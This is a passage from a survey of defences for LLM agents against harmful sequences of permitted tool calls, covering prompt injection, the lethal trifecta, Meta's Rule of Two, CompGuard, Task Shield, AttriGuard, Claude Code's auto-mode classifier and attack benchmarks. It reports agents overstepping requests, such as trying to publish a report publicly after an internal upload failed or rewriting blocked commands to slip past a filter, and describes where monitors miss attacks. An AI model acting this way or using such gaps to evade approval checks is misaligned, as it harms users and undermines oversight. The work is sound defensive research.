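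Prudentia lets the model ask for endorsement but not for general permission to declassify data. Kolluri and colleagues preferred to have a person approve each message, because whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation.

Exceptions written in advance can also contain mistakes. Santos-Grueiro audited CXI's policies, which covered 149 fields across 24 types of action, and found 18 problems in the first version, nine of them severe. The problems included overly broad releases, approvals in ordinary language, and content that could trigger an action but was not marked as such. The final version had no problems that would prevent its use in the tests, but policies by other authors would need their own review.

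In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to fit exceptions to the task without asking the user each time. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model reads the user's request and decides which sources may supply each sensitive argument. If the user asks the agent to follow Alice's email, a value may come from Alice's authenticated address but not from a message that merely claims to be hers. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary software checks that the value appears in an accepted source.

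On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to discover the next step as they work, ROPE kept the attack success rate at 0.2–0.3% across four models. With GPT-4o-mini and no attacks, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without a defence. With three other defences that had similarly low attack success rates, it completed between 6.7% and 18.3%.

ROPE's check confirms where a value came from, not whether it is right. In the earlier example of an invoice with a changed account number, the check could stop a fraudster who only imitates the supplier. But if the fraudster has taken over the supplier's real email account, the new number comes from an authenticated sender the user told the agent to trust.

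## The case for never granting dangerous combinations of access

A defence that tracks data has to follow each value through the agent and get every exception right. Some security researchers prefer to limit what the agent can access. If an agent never has all the access that a kind of attack requires, no sequence of its tool calls can carry out that attack. For example, an agent can leak private data only if it can both read the data and send it out.

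### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three kinds of access that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control, and
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away.

He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took to the attacker. The model might still follow the hidden instruction, but it could no longer send the data out.

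Willison worries more about people who assemble their own agents from tools by different developers, because no vendor checks the combination. A single tool, such as an email tool, can also supply all three kinds of access. It is also hard to list every way data can leave, since loading an image from a website or clicking a link can send data in the request. He distrusts filters that catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security, and advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

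### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta adapted the name from a guideline that Willison describes in *Chromium Docs* (2025) for Google's Chromium browser. Chromium's developers may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

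If *P*(*t*) is the set of properties that tool *t* gives an agent, the rule for a session with *n* tools is

*P*(*t*₁) ∪ *P*(*t*₂) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*t*ₙ) ≠ {A, B, C}

This condition does not depend on the order of the calls, so a designer has to classify each tool only once and can ignore the millions of sequences in which an agent might call them. The result also does not depend on how well the model resists injection.

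Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. It would normally have all three properties, but designers can remove any one of them.

| Property removed | Change to the email assistant | Another of Meta's examples |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders | A coding agent that filters its sources by author |
| B: sensitive access | It runs in a test environment without sensitive data | A research agent in an isolated browser with no saved logins |
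| C: change or communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | A travel assistant that asks before making a booking |

An agent can also exchange one property for another during a session. Meta describes an agent that first uses the internet and permanently loses the ability to communicate once it opens internal systems. The two-state payroll rule works similarly. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent.

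### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms have long restricted people's access based on what each person has already seen. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) models one such policy mathematically. The policy, which the UK Stock Exchange's rules made a legal requirement, prevents an analyst with inside knowledge of one company from advising that company's competitor.

The model groups files by company and puts competing companies in the same "conflict of interest class". A new analyst may open any company's files, but doing so blocks access to the files of every other company in that class. For example, an analyst who starts with Oil Company A can still open Bank A's files but not Oil Company B's.

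A second rule prevents analysts from passing secrets through shared files. Suppose one analyst works on Oil Company A and Bank A, while another works on Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, the second can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore let an analyst write to a company's files only if the analyst cannot read confidential files from any other company. Information that no longer identifies its company can move freely.

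This protection makes a system much less useful. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024) shows that opening a second company's files can take away permission to write to the first. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that a user could write to only one object, and only early on. An agent under a similar rule would become less able to act as it read from more sources.

The Chinese Wall forbids access to the data of any two companies in the same class, whereas the Rule of Two permits any two of its three properties and forbids combining all three. They also differ in when a restriction ends. Brewer and Nash apply the wall to the person, because otherwise an analyst could open competitors' files through different programs. Meta lets an agent start again with an empty context. This makes sense because the model retains nothing from the previous session, but any file the agent saved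 may still contain the data.

### CompGuard and permission for one tool at a time

CompGuard, the defence that Shah and Kathrotia built for coding agents, limits access separately for each tool call:

1. Every tool has a contract that lists the files it may use, the internet domains it may contact and the settings it may read. CompGuard checks the tool's code for undeclared ways of running other programs and stores a fingerprint of the contract to detect changes.
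2. When the agent calls a tool, CompGuard issues a temporary permission, or lease, based on that contract. Only one lease can be active at a time.
3. When the tool finishes, CompGuard cancels the lease and kills every process the tool started, so the next tool inherits no open connections or permissions.

CompGuard also tracks sensitive values, using a form of information-flow control, because leases alone would not prevent a leak. One tool could copy a password into a temporary file, and the next could send that file under its own lease. CompGuard lets a message out only if the user's original request called for outside reporting, the message contains no tracked secret, and the tool's contract includes the destination.

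Checks on tool names and arguments miss what a script does once it starts, so CompGuard enforces many of its limits in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel handles every request to open a file or connection, no matter how the agent wrote the command.

Shah and Kathrotia tested this choice by replacing the full defence with a filter that looked for suspicious text in commands. In 30 tasks where an attack tried to run unauthorised commands, the attack succeeded 19 times with the filter and 17 times with no defence. The difference is too small to show that the filter made things worse, but it did not help. When the filter returned an error, the model often rewrote the command in a form that the filter missed. None of these attacks succeeded against the full system.

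Undefended agents carried out most of the benchmark's harmful tasks. CompGuard stopped every attack that reached a forbidden action, a block rate of 100%. A stricter measure, which counted any trace of success, averaged 0.8% across the eight types of harm in the main test. This figure comes from two attacks. In one, 18 bytes of a dummy secret reached a listener on the same machine before CompGuard killed the process. In the other, a settings file changed briefly before CompGuard restored it.

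Agents with CompGuard solved 98 of 100 ordinary development tasks, while undefended agents solved 91 and ran out of turns on the other nine. Shah and Kathrotia attribute the improvement to early refusals, which stopped agents from pursuing changes outside the task.

The final version reduced false alarms from 10.0% to 2.0% by tracking each setting in a configuration file separately. These files often hold a password beside harmless settings, such as a port number, and an earlier version treated everything in them as secret. The two remaining false alarms involved security certificates, which look as random as passwords.

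CompGuard raised no false alarms in 615 tool calls from a separate set of cloud-computing incidents. The agents in that test had read-only diagnostic tools, so they could do little that might look dangerous.

Shah and Kathrotia created both the defence and the main benchmark, and both use the same list of eight hazards. An independent test could include harms missing from that list, or tools with less accurate contracts.

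### Working out what a tool can do

A rule about combinations of access fails if someone misclassifies a tool. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool whose description mentions only that it writes files, but whose code also sends usage statistics over the network. Nobody choosing tools by their descriptions would notice that this one provides a route for data to leave the system.

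Their prototype analyses a tool's code to find every effect the tool could have, such as writing a file or contacting a server. It sends a summary of these effects to software on the user's side, which checks it against a policy before each call.

Code analysis can show that a tool writes files, but it cannot always predict which file the agent will choose. Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to put small sandboxes around such operations. Each sandbox checks the actual file or network address when the tool runs, and the analysis confirms that the developer has sandboxed every operation that needs it.

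The researchers replayed three recorded scenarios, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable version. The prototype made the right decision in all six cases. Code analysis alone blocked all three unacceptable versions but also one acceptable one. A conventional sandbox with fixed rules allowed two unacceptable versions and blocked one acceptable one.

Six cases are enough to demonstrate the idea but not to estimate an error rate. The researchers also assumed that something else would supply the correct policy for each request. The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, and reliable analysis would be harder in Python and JavaScript, which many tool developers use. If the prototype blocks the last call in a series, the effects of the earlier calls remain.

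### Harm that does not need a way out

The lethal trifecta describes data theft, but permitted calls can do other kinds of damage. Six of the eight hazards in Shah and Kathrotia's benchmark are not leaks, including overwriting a production database's files, weakening encryption settings and giving a database user excessive privileges. Blocking outside messages prevents none of these, so CompGuard needs other measures, such as making system files read-only and requiring a person to approve changes to files that run automatically later.

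In *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison acknowledged this limit and praised Meta for including changes as well as communication. He objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter to the user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

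With this broad definition, the Rule of Two covers destructive attacks as well as leaks, but it also rules out more tasks. A folder of family photographs is sensitive if losing it would matter, so an agent that reads strangers' emails could not freely reorganise the folder, even without internet access.

An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, an assistant that can only read mail may write a misleading summary. Meta treats this as less serious and outside the rule's scope.

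Leaks can also happen without untrusted input. Adam and colleagues saw Claude Haiku 4.5 copy a configuration file into a project and later publish the project, along with the secret key in the file. The user had asked for both steps. The agent needed only access to private data and a way to send it out, a pair that the Rule of Two permits. Meta says the rule is not meant to prevent agents' mistakes.

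### Tasks that need all three

The most common objection is that many agents are useful because they have the forbidden combination. Meta's own email assistant normally needs all three properties. *ASTELD* (2026) reports a Microsoft analysis that found all three parts of the trifecta in OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, by design.

Combinations that look dangerous are also common among add-ons. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, scanned 1,520 public skills for ten forbidden combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. They found at least one such combination in 57.2% of the skills. The remaining 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, 22.25% of which created a forbidden combination when installed together.

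Most of these combinations were probably harmless. The scanner deliberately erred towards raising alarms and sometimes counted an ability that a skill's description merely mentioned. After a person reviewed a sample of 200 matches between a pair and a forbidden combination, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all matches were real risks. A marketplace that acted on every match would therefore face more than four false alarms for each real risk. Forbidding the ten combinations is also stricter than forbidding the trifecta, because most of the ten contain only two abilities and none requires exposure to untrusted text.

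How much harmless work these restrictions block depends partly on how finely a system distinguishes between kinds of access. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, compared two ways of restricting coding agents after they read outside material. A yes-or-no lock rejected 10 of 12 harmless workflows. A system with several levels of trust and secrecy rejected none, and it blocked all 12 attacks. After an agent reads a public bug report, this system still lets it edit code and run isolated tests, but not use the network. The test was small, and the researchers evaluated their own design.

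Finer distinctions cannot make every task safe. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that some tasks in standard benchmarks require an agent to act on untrusted content it cannot verify. No agent can complete those tasks with a guarantee of safety.

### Splitting the task or asking a person

Supporters of the rule often propose dividing the work between agents. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent, which takes the privileged actions. The hints must be short because if the first agent could forward whole documents, the second would read untrusted text while having access to private data and a way to send it out.

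*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar division for web browsing. The main agent sees only the trusted parts of a page. To learn something from the rest, it queries a separate model whose answers must fit a fixed format, much as in FIDES. The main agent can find all the pink shirts in a shop on its own, but it needs the separate model to learn what customers wrote in their reviews. A dishonest review can still lead the separate model to give a false answer.

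Brewer and Nash faced a similar staffing problem: a firm needs at least five analysts to cover a class of five competing companies, and more if several analysts choose the same company. Two agents are enough to divide the trifecta's three kinds of access, but they still need a safe way to exchange information.

Asking a person to approve an action keeps the task in one session. This works best when requests are rare, because users may confirm warnings blindly, as Meta also cautions. CompGuard requests approval only for lasting changes to critical files, such as scripts that run automatically, and made no such requests in 200 ordinary tasks. An email assistant that asked before every reply would interrupt its user much more often.

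Developers are already replacing some of these approvals with software. In his posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", Willison notes that Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Meta accepts that some popular uses will not fit its rule easily, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. It is looking into whether other AI agents could supervise them, but protection would then depend again on a model's judgement.

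## The case for judging actions by the user's purpose

An agent that copies a customer database to another server may be making the backup its user asked for, or a copy that nobody asked for. In both cases, the agent can use the same tools in the same order on the same data. Some researchers conclude that no rule about order, origin or access can replace judging what the task requires.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that users cannot list in advance every permission an agent will need, so something has to judge whether each action fits the user's intent. Either a model infers that intent, or people express it through policies and approvals. Wang and colleagues find that most of the defences they reviewed share this aim. CaMeL, for instance, fixes the agent's plan as an indirect way of keeping it to what the user wanted.

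### Checking each call against the request

An early defence of this kind is Task Shield, which Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built to ask whether an action serves the user's task instead of whether it looks harmful. A language model reads the conversation, including tool results, and extracts every instruction in it. The user's instructions become a list of goals. For any other instruction or proposed tool call *e*, the model scores its contribution to each goal *t* from 0 to 1, and Task Shield adds up the scores:

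*C*(*e*) = Σ *c*(*e*, *t*)

Task Shield blocks a tool call if its total contribution to the user's goals is zero, and reminds the agent of those goals. An agent asked to book a meeting room can check which rooms are free, because that contributes to the booking. If the user asked only for a summary, Task Shield blocks the agent from posting it on social media, since posting doesn't contribute to that request.

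On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and judge, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest of three attacks from 47.69% to 2.07%. It also raised the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%. These were fixed attacks on one benchmark, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the judge might succeed more often.

The extra model calls slow the agent down. When Wang and colleagues tested Task Shield with GPT-4o-mini, tasks took about three times as long as they did without a defence. Their benchmark, AgentPI, consists of tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds along the way. None of the defences they tested, including Task Shield, reliably stopped attacks that altered an argument, corrupted a calculation or changed which of two branches the agent took.

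A harmful action can easily pass a check for whether it contributes to the user's goal. In the earlier example of the altered invoice, paying the fraudster's account still looks like a step towards what the user asked for.

### Asking what caused a call

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, look for the cause of a call. Their system tests whether the agent would still make the call if outside text had less power to direct it:

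1. The agent proposes a tool call as usual.
2. Another model rewrites the tool results to weaken anything that works as a command, while keeping the facts. For example, a direct order to send a report becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send it.
3. AttriGuard gives the agent the same request and the same past actions, but with the rewritten results, and asks again for the next call.
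4. If the same call appears, the original goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, a model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. If the agent no longer uses that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.

Ideally, the system would measure the influence of outside text on a call *c* as

log *p*(*c* | original results) − log *p*(*c* | rewritten results)

where *p* is the probability that the agent makes the call. The services that host commercial models do not reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses the call's reappearance as a rough substitute.

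The agent keeps working from the original text because rewriting loses details. In one test with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent completed 62% of its tasks when it worked only from rewritten text, compared with 71% when it worked from the original.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard against four fixed attacks on AgentDojo. None succeeded against protected agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Without a defence, the strongest attack succeeded about 33% of the time against the Gemini agent and 22% against the Llama agent. With no attack, the Gemini agent protected by AttriGuard completed 67% of tasks and the Llama agent 54%. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but its agents completed only 38% and 37% of tasks, respectively. AttriGuard roughly tripled the average running time, to between 32 and 41 seconds, while CaMeL took 165 seconds with Gemini.

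The researchers then let an automated attacker study the defence and make 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in four cases against Gemini and six against Llama. MELON, a rival defence, had stopped every fixed attack on the Gemini agent in the same 61 cases, but failed against the automated attacker in 82% of them.

AttriGuard is not designed to protect a user who leaves the choice of actions entirely to text that an attacker can edit, for example by asking the agent to complete a shared to-do list. He et al. removed such cases from their test because the outside text is a legitimate cause of the agent's actions. The method also does not cover harmful calls that the agent would have made without the outside text.

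### A second model as approver

Claude Code's auto mode is the most widely used system of this type described here. By November 2026 it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model, called a classifier, that decides whether to approve an agent's riskier calls, such as shell commands. Many other calls, including reading files and editing those in the project folder, don't need its approval. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls so far, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve, or the tool results, which may contain an outsider's text. It first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons about any call it flagged before making a final decision.

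The classifier's instructions define consent narrowly. A request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and auto mode stopped the agent when it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

Anthropic measured each pass on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First pass only | Both passes |
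|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for actions that overstep a request could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged the user's purpose, wrongly classifying the action as one the user had agreed to.

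Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the developers gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. In a separate outside test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models without it.

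### People as approvers

Asking users what they want should avoid the problem of inferring it, but only if they read the question. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove that people approve carelessly.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and in each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

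The classifier alone blocked 937 of the commands. Requiring human approval as well would have stopped only six more.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and they might have read more carefully if their own data had been at risk. A product decision at Anthropic also depended on the result. Still, the gap is large, and data from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of this difference.

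Frequent prompts also drive people to switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts disabled.

Asking users about bigger decisions may work better. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This fits the approach of Kolluri and colleagues, who used data labels to reduce the number of approvals an agent needs. But an agent writes its plan before it knows what it will find, so some decisions will still come up during the work.

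### What the judge can see

A judge that receives only the user's request and the current call still checks calls one at a time, though against a better criterion. It accepts any sequence in which each call, taken alone, seems to serve the task. *StepGuard* (2026) instructs its single-step judge to reject an action that "materially advances a harmful workflow", but a judge can apply that test only if it has some information about the workflow. StepGuard's separate instructions for judging a full run cover everything that happened in it, but by the end of the run the harm may already have happened.

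Task Shield and auto mode avoid the worst of this by considering earlier messages or calls. But auto mode's record omits tool results, which matters for the two banking runs that Kekatos and colleagues compared. Both runs made the same calls in the same order, so without the results, a judge cannot tell whether the account number came from the transaction history or from a stranger's email. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep hostile text away from the classifier. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the set of actions that overstepped a request.

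The text of a command also may not show what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. Depending on the project's settings file, the command can delete either temporary files or the source code and its history, so a judge that reads only the command cannot tell which it will delete.

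The Caper system runs each command in a sealed container with no network access and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

To test this, Wu and colleagues built YoloFS-Ext, a set of 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They varied the information given to the model responsible for approval.

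| Evidence given to the approving model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Giving the judge more of the conversation made it flag more commands as suspicious but didn't help it distinguish between the pairs. Showing it the commands' observed effects did help, but added about half a second to each approved command.

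The last row counts against the idea that judgement must rest on the user's purpose, because the judge did best when it was given no information about the request. However, the harm in this benchmark is always damage to a file that the task gave no reason to touch, so the judge can detect it from the effects alone. A harder test of purpose would include pairs of tasks in which the user wants the same deletion in only one of them.

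Wu and colleagues also replaced auto mode's built-in classifier in Claude Code with Caper. The share of tasks ending in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER, a broader benchmark of coding tasks. Both approvers used the same OpenAI model as judge and worked with an agent from another developer, so the comparison tests auto mode's design, not the models Anthropic runs.

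A trial run works only if the command's effects stay inside the container. A payment or an email can't be undone, so Caper blocks network access during the trial. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to the defence.

### Judgement on top of fixed rules

Models can judge permission well when it is written down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios in which an identical operation is allowed in two contexts and forbidden in two others. For example, a refund might be allowed while a manager's delegation is active but not after it is withdrawn. Two of the eight automated reviewers tested judged all 160 test cases correctly. Another, designed to spot unsafe content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. These cases spelled out who had authorised what, whereas auto mode's misses mostly came from vague requests.

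A high number of blocked actions can also make a model's judgement look better than it is. With one answer format, a small model let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but 58 were blocked only because the software could not read the model's reply. Because of the same fault, only 10 of the 80 permitted operations could run. Forcing the model to answer in a fixed format raised that number to 71, and still no forbidden operation got through.

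Adding a second judge can prevent wrong approvals, but it can also block many more legitimate requests. Of 1,215 access requests from public examples, the best model wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. Requiring a second model to agree removed the wrong approval but blocked another 171 legitimate requests.

Supporters of judgement do not usually propose relying on it alone. If a system permits only the calls that both its fixed rules and a judge allow, the judge's mistakes may block useful work but cannot weaken any guarantee that the rules provide. The guarantee is lost if the judge can overrule the rules, as in the evaluated version of PACE, where a second check can restore a blocked call.

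Auto mode has a partial version of this arrangement. Its decisions depend heavily on what the user has asked for. In tests for *Ajar* (2026), it allowed every call it was shown when the instruction came from the user. Anthropic has since described "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Organisations can add their own, and these apply even if a user asks for the action. But the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs in the category. The two-state payroll rule doesn't depend on that judgement, because it blocks outside mail whatever its apparent purpose.

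Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocked calls in a row or 20 in a session, which limits how long an agent can keep trying. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

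## Does harmful composition need an injected instruction?

Researchers have produced harmful sequences of permitted calls without an instruction hidden in outside text, so instruction marking covers only part of the problem. It is hard to say how large that part is, because few studies directly compare the possible causes.

A harmful sequence can start with

- an injected instruction that the agent obeys,
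- untrusted data that gives no order but changes a value the agent uses or a judgement it makes,
- a request from someone the agent should obey, or
- the agent's own poor planning, with no attacker involved.

The number of harmful runs to expect from an agent depends on how often each trigger *t* arises and how often it then leads to harm:

expected harmful runs = Σ (number of times *t* arises) × *P*(harm | *t*)

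Marking untrusted text makes harm less likely when the trigger is an injected instruction. Benchmarks estimate the probability of harm given the triggers they include, but they don't measure how often those triggers occur in ordinary use.

### Four kinds of integrity

Qu and colleagues sort the problem by what an agent has to get right. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare an agent to a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the code, and a secure agent should likewise preserve the user's intent when it turns a request into tool calls. They argue that this requires four properties:

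- **Instruction integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user. If the user tells the agent to follow a recipe on a web page, the recipe's steps count as authorised.
- **Data flow integrity:** data passes between tool calls only in ways that its source and destination allow.
- **Judgement integrity:** outside text cannot distort the agent's decisions.
- **Tool integrity:** each tool does only what its developer declares.

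Marking untrusted text mainly protects the integrity of an agent's instructions. But Qu and colleagues point out that data can end up where it shouldn't even when every tool call matches the user's intent. For example, a user may ask an agent to debug a program and email a report to a colleague. Reading the program's settings file and sending the email are both correct steps, but the report may include a password from that file.

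They define judgement integrity with an equation. If *q* is the user's request, *d* is the data the agent has to assess, and δ is added text that should make no difference to the answer, then the agent's judgement *J* should satisfy

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

For example, an agent that reviews scientific papers should give a paper the same score whether or not its authors add a sentence praising it. This is the hardest property to enforce, because the agent must read the paper to review it. They judge that CaMeL fully enforces instruction and data flow integrity but neither of the other two properties. None of the 11 defences they examined fully enforces all four.

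### Comparing triggers on undefended agents

Shah and Kathrotia's benchmark has 360 harmful tasks in eight hazard classes. Undefended agents succeeded at these tasks in 72.9% of completed runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The five scanners that inspected each tool separately detected nothing. The Gemini 3.5 Flash results are partly broken down by trigger.

| Group of tasks | What sets off the sequence | Successful attacks |
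|---|---|---|
| Core chains | Not broken down by trigger | 223 of 280 (79.6%) |
| Injection | Instructions hidden in outside text | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |
| Delayed harm | A change that does damage during a later automated test | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |
| Several agents | A task that one agent divides up for another | 15 of 20 (75.0%) |

The tasks differ between triggers, so these figures don't show that injections are less dangerous than other triggers. With only 30 injection tasks, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 78%. Success also varied greatly by type of harm. Agents completed at least 94% of the core tasks in six of the eight hazard classes, but only 2 of 35 tasks that required sending data out covertly. The groups add up to 265 successes, seven more than the headline figure of 258, and six excluded runs don't fully explain the difference.

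The Flash models are smaller than the leading models, which developers have trained heavily against injections, so the 63.3% rate is a poor guide to how the leading models would behave. Shah and Kathrotia also built the test to evaluate their own defence, CompGuard.

*AgentLAB* (2026) compares triggers on a wider range of models, using 644 harmful tasks in 28 simulated environments. The table shows success rates for three of the paper's five attack types.

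| Model | Outside text introduces a harmful task | Outside text gradually shifts the agent's goal | A user makes a series of harmless-looking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 5.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 73.7% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 15.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 79.2% | 94.1% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every injected task but still carried out most of the harmful chains that a user requested. Even perfect resistance to one trigger is therefore weak evidence of resistance to others. *LPS-Bench* (2026) similarly found that, among 13 models, those that resisted direct injection did not necessarily resist misleading feedback from their environment.

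The columns are not a controlled comparison because each attack type has its own tasks. Some of the text used to shift an agent's goal is also worded as if it came from an authority, so it may work partly as an instruction. Stronger models are now available.

*AgentLAB* also found that spreading an injection over several steps raised its success rate against GPT-5.1 from 2.1% to 21.5%. A test that delivers the whole instruction at once may therefore overstate how well marking works.

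### Data that gives no order

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo. Injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while untrusted data that the model mistook for trusted data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. This is the closest existing comparison of the two kinds of attack, since the model and tools were the same. But the attacks had different goals, and a success could be a wrong answer to the user instead of a harmful sequence of calls.

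Outside text can also make an agent more likely to approve a risky request. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on risky requests in 118 cases covering areas such as finance, privacy and security. When the background information was unrelated to the request, the models approved 15.7% of requests on average. Related information raised this to 27.0%, and a strongly worded assessment from another skill, which did not authorise anything, raised it to 34.0%. GPT-5.5's approval rate rose from 2.9% to 17.6%, while GPT-5.4's fell slightly.

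In another test, they offered five models a harmful skill to install. On average, the models installed it in 1.1% of trials when no other skill had reviewed it, and in 83.9% when a review skill had endorsed it. Claude Opus 4.5 installed it only when it was endorsed, and then in every trial. For Opus 4.6, the endorsement raised the rate from zero to 25.2%.

Marking can indicate that a model should not follow instructions in a tool's output, but the model still has to determine whether to rely on the information in it. A model that ignored all reviews and assessments could not do tasks that depend on them.

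### Requests from someone the agent should obey

Marking untrusted text does not help when the harmful request comes from the user, or from someone who has taken over the user's account, because the request has the user's authority. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) found across 483 cases that sequences of tool calls that each looked harmless led agents to harmful outcomes.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 cases in which harm builds up over several steps. Attacks succeeded 73.63% of the time against Anthropic's coding software, Claude Code, when it ran Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-Coder. Because Claude was not the model tested, this figure does not show how it would respond.

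The user may not need to describe the harmful chain. Xie and colleagues tested this with 150 pairs of skills. In each pair, one skill could find a target, such as a file or device, and the other could act on it. When the request used ordinary language and did not ask for a harmful chain, agents with both skills caused harm in 33.6% of trials. Telling them to use both skills raised the rate only to 35.9%.

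With only one skill of each pair, the rates were 0% and 1.4%. Such low rates are unsurprising, because a trial counted as harmful only if the agent found a target and then acted on it, which a single skill could hardly do. The differences between models are more informative. With both skills and the ordinary request, DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 1.3%.

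A supporter of marking could reply that stopping malicious users is a separate problem, since marking is meant to protect users from outsiders. This is fair when the requester has authority over whatever the agent damages, but weaker when an honest user has pasted in an outsider's work order.

### Harm with no attacker

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) distinguishes ordinary slips, such as clicking the wrong button, from cases where an agent works towards a harmful outcome the user did not want. Cases of the second kind can arise even when the user's instruction and everything the agent reads are harmless.

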